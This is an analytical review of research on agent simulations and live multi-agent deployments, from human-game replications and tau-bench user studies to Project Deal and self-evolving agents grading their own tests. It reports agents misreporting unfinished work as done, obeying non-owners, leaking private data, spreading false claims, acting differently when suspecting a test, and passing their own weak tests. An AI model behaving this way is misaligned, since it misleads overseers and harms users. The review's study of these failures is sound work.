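In an experiment published by Jordan and colleagues in 2016, a bystander watches someone with $10 refuse to share it. The bystander can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. A new player then decides how much money to send the bystander. The experimenter triples that amount, and the bystander decides how much to return. Players sent more money to bystanders who had punished, and those bystanders returned a larger share.

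The simplest agents punished the selfish player every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare. Giving each agent a persona with a background and personality produced some variety. But choosers still sent punishers and non-punishers almost the same amount until they were also prompted to consider what kind of person their partner was, an addition Cross and colleagues call a theory of mind component.

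| Average share of the money | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and partner prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 48% | 50% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 59% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 49% | 45% |

With both prompts, the agents reproduced the two human effects, although the gap in money sent was 9 points instead of 16. The agents were again too uniform. The standard deviation in the share sent was about 37 points or more among people and 16 or less among these agents.

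The other experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues in 2014, used a public goods game like the one in CoopEval, but with four players, 10 points each and a common fund that doubled. In one condition, players could send gossip about someone to that person's next group. In another, they could also vote to exclude a player for a round. Cross and colleagues looked for six human effects: three differences in contributions between conditions and three trends in contributions over time.

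Agents with personas and the partner prompt showed three of the six patterns seen in people. They contributed more when they could gossip, but their contributions did not decline without gossip as people's did. Adding a prompt that asked for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings brought the total to five. The agents still differed from people in the gossip condition, where people's contributions fell over time and the agents' stayed flat. A prompt about emotions made the match worse, because those agents contributed more with gossip alone than when they could also exclude others.

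These results show that small changes in an agent's harness can determine whether a human effect appears. They are weaker evidence about human psychology. Cross and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the right direction, whatever its size. They also kept adding prompts until most of the known results appeared, and GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of both experiments.

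A better test is whether the finished agents can predict something new. In the simulations, 64.8% of agents punished when the next player would know about it, and 48.9% did when nobody would. Cross and colleagues interpret the 16-point difference as the part of punishment that comes from concern for reputation. In another simulation, discussion before each round raised group contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points, out of a possible 40. The researchers did not test either prediction on people, so for now the results apply only to GPT-4o agents.

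### When one model wrote both sides

In some early simulations of conversation, a single model was given both characters' private goals and wrote the whole dialogue. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with giving each character its own agent, which was given only that character's goals. The comparison used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both long out of date.

The all-knowing model made social tasks look easier than they were for separate agents. When characters bargained over a sale, they reached a deal in 94% of the all-knowing model's dialogues, compared with 30% of those between separate agents. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The all-knowing model first mentioned the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate agents. Its characters appeared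 to guess the name because the model had seen both lists of friends.

Training GPT-3.5 on these scripted dialogues raised the deal rate of separate agents to 93% but barely helped them find common friends. The agents had probably learned to agree more readily, but they no longer had an all-knowing model to supply the friend's name. The researchers also found that Smallville's initial code used an all-knowing model to generate conversations, which the Smallville paper had not mentioned. Word of the Valentine's Day party may therefore have spread more smoothly than it would have between separate agents.

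### Simulated and real customers in tau-bench

Customer-service tests now usually give the simulated user instructions that the service agent can't see. In tau-bench, a widely used example, the user receives a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent has to ask for the information it needs, follow the company's policies and use tools to change a database. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

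In 2026, two teams replaced the simulated customer with people.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Service agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Participants | about 340, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, in the US |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | up to 77.8% |

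Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested 31 simulated users. The 14-point gap in the table applies to the one most favourable to the service agent, so a typical gap would be smaller. Still, most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than real people did. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse. The researchers attribute this to these four models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

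Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which participants had followed their instructions well enough. Real customers are not screened this way, so the true gap between simulated and real people could be larger.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the agent's average success rate differed by only 5 points between simulated and real users, but larger errors in both directions partly cancelled out in that average. They grouped the tasks into difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with simulated users. On tasks where it always failed in those runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of the runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants. The gap averaged 15.1 points across all the difficulty levels.

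Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent may fail a task five times in a row because the task is very hard or because the agent was unlucky. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Success on the "impossible" tasks would therefore tend to rise in a new set of runs even with the same simulated user. This effect can't easily explain the 21-point drop on the tasks of medium difficulty.

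The match also depended on who the real customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, it was nearly 19 percentage points, although one of these groups had only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and did not differ significantly between countries. A company that tested only with simulated users would have seen a success rate close to that for the White participants and missed the lower rate for the Black participants.

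Changing the model that simulated the customer also changed the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A 9-point difference could easily change the ranking of two competing service agents if their developers used different simulated customers.

### Patience, clarity and errors

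Simulated users tended to be more polite and thorough than real people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and about 15% contained a polite expression, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant was asked for a name and ZIP code and gave only those, later had to look for other details, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed its choices in detail and finished in three turns.

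People also got annoyed. When the agent retrieved the wrong airline booking, one participant repeated "Wrong reservation" without explaining further. GPT-4o apologised in the same situation and suggested continuing with something else. Across all conversations, it proposed a change of approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted words and phrases without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so these figures are only a rough measure of patience.

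GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, sounded certain in about 11% of its messages, compared with 1% of people's messages.

Service agents failed for different reasons with real people than with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused each failure.

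| Who caused the failure | Conversations with people | Conversations with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | 28 | 18 |
| The service agent | 11 | 22 |
| Both of them | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes. With real customers, it might help more to make the agent notice when someone has misunderstood something or left out part of a request.

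Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person when simulating a user, but it became less realistic overall. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people.

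Zhou and colleagues measured realism with an index from 0 to 100 that averages four scores for behaviour, one for task success and one for ratings of the agent. Each behaviour score compares a model's value M with the human value H, using the formula 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H). For politeness, GPT-4o scored 100 × 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the full index. Different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a better benchmark than 100 because people vary too. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

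### Simulated customers as judges

Some tests also ask the simulated user to rate the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

The automatic database check was also a poor substitute for people's opinions. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record. But tau-bench also has known faults in its tasks and scoring, so the success rates with people are imperfect measures of good service too.

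Both studies paid participants to play customers. Someone whose own money is at stake might be less patient, or more careful to give the right order number. The comparisons therefore bring the tests closer to real use but do not fully reproduce it.

### When the match to people doesn't matter

A simulation's poor match to people undermines claims about people, but many of the simulations in earlier sections support claims about agents. When several copies of a model empty GovSim's lake, the result is evidence of how that model manages a shared resource under those instructions, whether or not villagers would have fished more carefully. Similarly, Llama 4's uniformity makes it a poor model of 625 students, but it could accurately represent 625 deployed agents running on Llama 4.

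Tests of how agents treat each other need a different kind of realism. The models, prompts, tools and mix of partners should resemble those in actual use, and the agents should have correct information about whom they are dealing with. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told every agent that its neighbours "are humans", although they were AI agents, and report that this wording substantially affected behaviour. The cooperation rates they measured may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents would treat neighbours they knew to be AI.

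A test can be unrealistic for one purpose and suitable for another. A simulated customer who is polite, supplies complete information and never loses patience is a poor substitute for most people with a faulty air purifier, but may be a good substitute for a shopping agent sent to return one.

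## Agents acting for and among real people

In most of the studies so far, the agents could not cost anyone money or lose anyone's email. Agents in live settings can do both, and people respond in ways that no designer scripted. But live events usually happen only once, which makes it hard to tell what caused their outcomes. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by running the same flea market four times in parallel.

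### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market held in December 2025 among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped that agent's instructions.

The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. The software picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure. The employees couldn't step in, and the agents didn't ask them to approve a price.

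Four independent copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one of the all-Opus markets. The employees learned which one after answering a survey about the results of all four, and then met to exchange their goods.

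In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, although people who volunteer their belongings for an experiment at an AI company are probably more easily satisfied than most. Some purchases were odd. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he had, and another, whose owner had told it to choose a present for itself, bought 19 ping-pong balls.

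### What the stronger model gained

The table shows how much better people did with Opus than with Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
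| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The evidence for Opus's advantage comes from the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands. This is only a limited weakness, because the agents' work ended with the agreement in every copy of the market. Anthropic was also careful to compare each person's number of deals with Opus and with Haiku, and each item's price with its price in other copies. For example, a folding bike in need of repair went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

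Two extra deals is a large difference, since people averaged about 5.7 deals per market (782 deals across the four markets, each with a buyer and a seller). The price differences are also large, since half the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic cautions that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was also better at picking promising trades.

However, the price advantage would nearly vanish if everyone had the stronger model. Switching both sides from Haiku to Opus would change the average price by only $0.23 (2.68 − 2.45), so most of what an Opus user gained on price came from the other party. Opus users may also have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku users. The real market, where everyone used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. That is only one market, but there is no sign in it that better agents increased total trade.

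People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale whose two ends meant that one side or the other had been treated unfairly. Anthropic infers that people with weaker agents may not notice that they are losing out. The ratings are consistent with this, but an average near the middle could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

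The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If each person were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (sign test, p = 0.345), so the result neither establishes nor rules out a preference. A significant result would have required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer the same model's results. Even if 70% of people in general preferred the stronger model's results, a sample this small would fail to reach significance about half the time.

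Instructions to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices, and the gap was not significant after accounting for that. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), which is close to the estimated advantage of Opus on the same measure. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of instructions, especially since people chose their own instructions while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

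### A book swap and a synthetic market

Anthropic couldn't calculate how close the trades in Project Deal came to the best possible ones, because nobody knew how much each person valued each item. The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), addressed this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check the agents against those rankings.

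A typical agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the conversation still gave the agents only a rough idea of what people wanted. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked this information, not because they traded badly.

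Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the researchers themselves varied the instructions.

In a fully synthetic market, the researchers write every customer's preferences, so they can work out the ideal result. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created one at Microsoft with invented restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, without knowing which businesses qualify. The businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget. Agents can search, send and fetch messages, propose an order and pay, so a purchase goes through all the usual stages.

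The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search tool worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. Project Deal could not have revealed such a bias, because its software chose whose turn it was at random. In an open market, businesses could exploit the bias by answering first and offering less. The tests used models from 2025, so newer ones may show less of it.

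Groups can also do worse when each person has a separate agent than when one agent serves everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found this in all four of its environments, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as placing a group food order or dividing a computing budget. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people. Having a team leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders. The users were simulated, and real people might have noticed and corrected false claims about what they wanted.

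### When people can talk to the agent

The employees in Project Deal spoke to Claude only before trading began. In an earlier experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the office lunchroom, and Anthropic staff could bargain with it directly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that they goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The models and rules differed, but Project Deal probably went smoothly in part because people had no chance to talk the agents into giving up their goods.

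In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to interact with six agents for two weeks in February 2026 and look for ways to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model lasting memory, scheduled tasks and access to messaging. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and edit its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

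Shapira et al. list ten security failures and six cases of safe behaviour on the project's website. The agents obeyed people with no authority over them, revealed private information, filled their storage, accepted false identities, and passed harmful instructions to one another. Several times, an agent reported finishing a job it had not done. But one agent rejected more than 14 attempts to trick it into following unauthorised instructions, and another refused to tamper with stored emails however its visitor justified the request.

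Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, so these numbers are not failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. A properly configured agent might fail much less often.

One of the safer cases involved reputation. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like part of an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then announced that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher. Doug's warning was spontaneous gossip about a person, and it was more informative than the mostly positive gossip in RepuNet. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy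 in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have trusted the same researcher the next time.

### Records that nobody used in the AI Village

Losing information in this way is a recurring problem in the AI Village, a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the project in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and grew in just over a year to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents use models from several companies, so the Village is a form of cross-play. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as raising money for charity, and can use email, shared documents and their own virtual computers.

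After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the shorter version. Conclusions tend to survive this process better than their caveats. If a caveat had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Without the caveat, an agent that later read its file would find a statement that a problem was solved and have no reason to check it.

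The agents try to compensate by writing many onboarding guides, handoff notes, histories and lists of lessons learned. But they don't direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they had already recorded. Even after they could search the Village's history, they made little practical use of it. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artifacts. Information there became more stable when later agents read, changed and recombined the artifacts. Unused artifacts did little to create a collective memory.

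Persistence therefore depends on retrieval as well as storage. Smallville's harness retrieved memories for its agents. An agent in the Village receives its own memory file automatically, but it has to think to look for a guide that another agent wrote. This probably explains part of the problem, and a simple test would be to have the harness supply relevant records automatically.

Memory can also drift as errors in it grow. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a website to help people check which benefits they could get, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated this reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved it for future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were falsely telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

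An undeserved bad reputation lasted in much the same way. In one project, the agents built a game while secretly assigned saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. The group voted out suspects, and it expelled an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand. One of them then recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any agent that relied on this record would distrust Claude Code for something it had not done.

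These episodes are a small selection from more than a year of activity, and there was no comparison group. They show that such failures occur among agents from different companies, but not how common the failures are or whether newer models are less prone to them.

### What a sandbox leaves out

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by how they arose and how separate they are from the human economy. Magentic Marketplace is fully separate, since none of its money or goods can leave. The real market in Project Deal was open to the human economy, while its three copies were not. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large agent economy to emerge without much planning and to be closely connected to the human one. In such an economy, mistakes and losses can spread to people who never used an agent.

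Requests from people are also less complete than those in a test. One owner in Agents of Chaos told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop, and the team spent several days refining the instruction. A test designer usually has to settle such details in advance to score the answers.

Agents in a live setting can harm real people, unlike agents that empty the simulated lake in GovSim. An agent called Ash, for example, published researchers' names without their consent. One researcher then used this breach of privacy to press for bigger and bigger concessions. Ash refused more than 12 times before giving in, so a test that made the request only once would have recorded a refusal.

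Repeated attempts to make an agent give in can succeed even if each is unlikely to. If an agent has a 5% chance of giving in each time, the chance that it gives in at least once in 13 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. An agent that deals with the public may face thousands of attempts, and these are not independent, because people change their approach after each refusal.

Some acts cannot be undone. Another researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and asked the researcher instead of its owner to confirm. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail but left the secret recoverable. In a simulation, the programmers could have restored the previous state.

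The study was run only once, which also makes it hard to compare models. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in eight of the 16 cases, while Flux, which ran on the same model, appears in one. But people tested Ash more than any other agent. The researchers approached the agents in different ways and could learn from earlier attempts, while the agents' memories kept changing. The study therefore can't show whether Claude would have resisted the pressure that worked on Kimi.

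Project Deal interviewed people about what they wanted, then ran four parallel markets from the same starting point. In two of them, Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could estimate what the same person would have got with a different agent. The real exchange at the end gave participants a reason to answer the interview seriously, as long as any market they saw might be the one that determined the exchange.

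This works only because people stay out of the trading. A journalist who has persuaded a shopkeeper to give away a fish can't approach three copies of the shop as if for the first time. The design restores control by removing the unscripted requests and the strangers testing the agent, which caused trouble in the two shops. A company with many customers could keep people in the experiment by giving each customer a randomly chosen model and comparing the results. This works less well when the agents also influence one another, as they do in the Village.

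### When agents suspect a test

Sandbox results are also a poor guide to deployment if models behave better when they recognise a test. Agents of Chaos describes a possible example. A researcher posing as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. Doug mentioned that the email might be a test of whether it would fall for manipulation, and Mira listed "a legitimate test from the lab" among the possible explanations.

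The agents were right to suspect a test, but it is unclear whether the suspicion made them more careful, because there was no matching case in which they had no reason to suspect one. Their check was also weak. They asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Neither agent seriously considered that possibility, and an owner who had really lost access would have had no way to convince them. In live use, mistaking a real emergency for a test could be as harmful as the reverse.

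Agents can misjudge their situation in other ways. In Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with someone's dog claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online. In CoopEval, Gemini recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma despite its neutral labels, so disguising a test doesn't always work.

Parallel markets would be a good way to measure the effect of such beliefs. Researchers could tell agents in some markets that people will exchange the goods and agents in others that the market is only a simulation, while keeping everything else the same. If the agents lied less or bargained less aggressively in the markets they believed were simulated, ordinary sandbox results would make them look more trustworthy than they are.

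## When self-evolving agents write their own tests

A *self-evolving agent* changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights to do better. Unlike the agents described so far, which could at most behave differently because they suspected a test, it may also write the test and use the result to decide which changes to keep. A higher score can then come from a better agent, an easier test or luck.

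### The self-evolution loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides self-improvement among a solver, a proposer and a gate. The solver does the tasks. The proposer, sometimes the same language model, suggests a change to the solver, and the gate accepts or rejects it after a test. The loop then repeats with the new version of the solver if the gate accepted the change, or with the old one if it didn't.

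For example, an agent that handles returns for a shop might find that it often refunds the wrong item. It could then add "check the order number first" to its instructions, try 100 practice cases with and without the new line, and keep the line if more cases succeed with it.

Many self-evolving agents change without updating the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their prompts and external memory, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds workflows, tools and skills to the parts that can change. Agents in Emergence World could also add tools, but only by a vote. In the donor game, agents rewrote their strategies but couldn't edit the program that calculated their payoffs. That program provided a fixed measure, which is missing when an agent can edit its own test.

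### Programs and tests that changed together

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents write both programs that play five Atari video games and the tests for those programs. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests and lasted ten rounds. In each round, a language model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The researchers measured the true score by running the final program for 30 complete games under changed conditions, such as a console that sometimes repeats the previous move. The agents never saw this score.

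The study covered seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, and often scored perfectly. In 15 of them, the program played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest got a perfect score on the agent's own tests but scored 0 in the actual game, compared with 68 for random play and about 42,000 for a human.

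These figures should be treated with some caution. Six of the 15 failures come from Pong, where the programs lost every point and scored −21, only slightly worse than the −20.7 from random play. A program can also pass a sensible test, such as moving the paddle towards the ball, and still lose the game. And the agents could not test for changed conditions they knew nothing about.

The changes within a run are better evidence. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek's program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout, so the agent had no warning that it was losing an ability it had gained.

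Guo and colleagues report that weaker agents tended to overwrite strategies that worked while keeping tests that were easy to pass. Stronger agents were more stable but misjudged how their programs would perform under the changed conditions. The published figures only loosely support this distinction. In one comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5's final program scored 9.5 points below its best one, a drop of more than half, while DeepSeek's final program scored about a third below its best.

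### What a sealed check changed

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but a program outside its control now determines which changes it keeps. The program runs the old and new versions on hidden cases. If the new version scores worse by more than a small margin, the program restores the old version along with its tests. It reports only whether the change passed, so the agent can't tune its work to the hidden score.

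The table shows average true scores on Breakout over three runs.

| Model | No gate | Agent's own tests as gate | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
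| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Making the agents' own tests stricter did not help. One rule let agents strengthen their tests but not weaken them, and another required each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no gate. Revealing the hidden scores lowered the result for five of the six models, although there were only three runs and the results varied widely (Doubao's three SEAL runs spanned 52 points). In three other games, SEAL improved the true score in 9 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in 2.

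It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the hidden cases and how much from being able to return to an older version. In the table, agents that used their own tests as a gate did no better on average than agents with no gate, but the number of changes the agents proposed could differ between conditions. When Guo and colleagues equalised that number for four models, the average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agents' own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the improvement in that smaller experiment needed no outside test.

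A hidden test can also be wrong. In a longer run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later changes, so the agent kept the worse version.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

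α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the visible evidence turns out for the two kinds of change. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both and 1 if it always tells them apart. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. *DoppelVet* gives a practical example of the problem, with pairs of changes that produce identical evidence for the agent's own checker but differ in safety. *DoppelVet* (2026) reports that comparing alternatives before accepting one cut the share of update sequences in which safety got worse from 30.39% to 0.43%.

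Self-written tests can still be useful despite the theorem, because the visible evidence may be good. The agents in *Verify by Doing* (2026) revised their own checking procedures without outside feedback and improved on average on three sets of tasks. The requirements stayed fixed, and the agents checked their results by interacting with them, though they sometimes misread the evidence.

### Why lucky changes accumulate

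Even if an agent can't edit the test, it can score higher by luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and it takes a test of 100 tasks. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The agent then tests 20 changes, none of which has any effect. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best version will score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59, an apparent gain of 9 points with no real improvement.

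Many self-evolving agents test one change at a time and keep it if the score rises. If each version is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, a change that has no effect scores higher about 47% of the time. A harmful change that lowers the true success rate from 50% to 45% still scores higher about 22% of the time. Over hundreds of rounds, the agent will keep many changes that scored higher only by chance.

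Part of the noise comes from some tasks being easier than others. A gate can remove it by giving both versions the same tasks and counting only those that one version solves and the other doesn't. A task is a win if only the new version solves it and a loss if only the old one does. Eight wins with no losses raise the score by the same amount as 20 wins with 12 losses, but they are stronger evidence that the new version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a win as a loss, and the probability would be 0.4% for eight wins in eight tasks and about 11% for 20 or more wins in 32.

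The change with 20 wins also breaks 12 tasks that the agent could already do. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in agents that edit a document describing their skills. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of maths problems, the agent failed 36.5% of the problems it had already solved under the usual rule. A gate that required reliable wins and limited losses reduced this to 0% and raised the final score from 34 to 49.

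### PACE and tests that stay valid at any time

In *PACE* (2026), ZayxShawn compares keeping every change that raises the score to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports whichever result reaches significance. PACE replaces that rule with a betting game. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on each task where the old and new versions get different results. A win for the new version multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The agent accepts the change if the money reaches 20, and keeps the old version if the tasks run out first.

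Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6 and 1.5⁷ is only about 17.1. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5%. If the new version is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss, so a bet cannot raise the expected amount of money ((1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1). Let P be the chance that the money ever reaches 20, and suppose betting stops when it does. The expected final amount is then at least 20P, but it can't exceed the starting amount of 1, so P ≤ 1/20 = 0.05.

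This result is called Ville's inequality. Statisticians call a test with this property *anytime-valid*, because the 5% limit holds no matter how often a researcher checks the result or when they stop. With an ordinary 5% test, a researcher who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

PACE's limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes may still accept up to five of them on average. The proof also assumes each change is fixed before its test. That assumption is unsafe once the agent has used earlier results on the same tasks to design new changes. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this reuse to experiment.

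The experiments used small, old Qwen2.5 models, and a separate model edited their prompts. The gate used 40 school maths problems, and the accepted changes were checked on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. Agents that kept every change that raised their score accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these did not help. Agents using PACE accepted only the real improvement. The largest model gained 74 percentage points with PACE and 54 without it, but this difference could be due to chance because the results without PACE varied so much.

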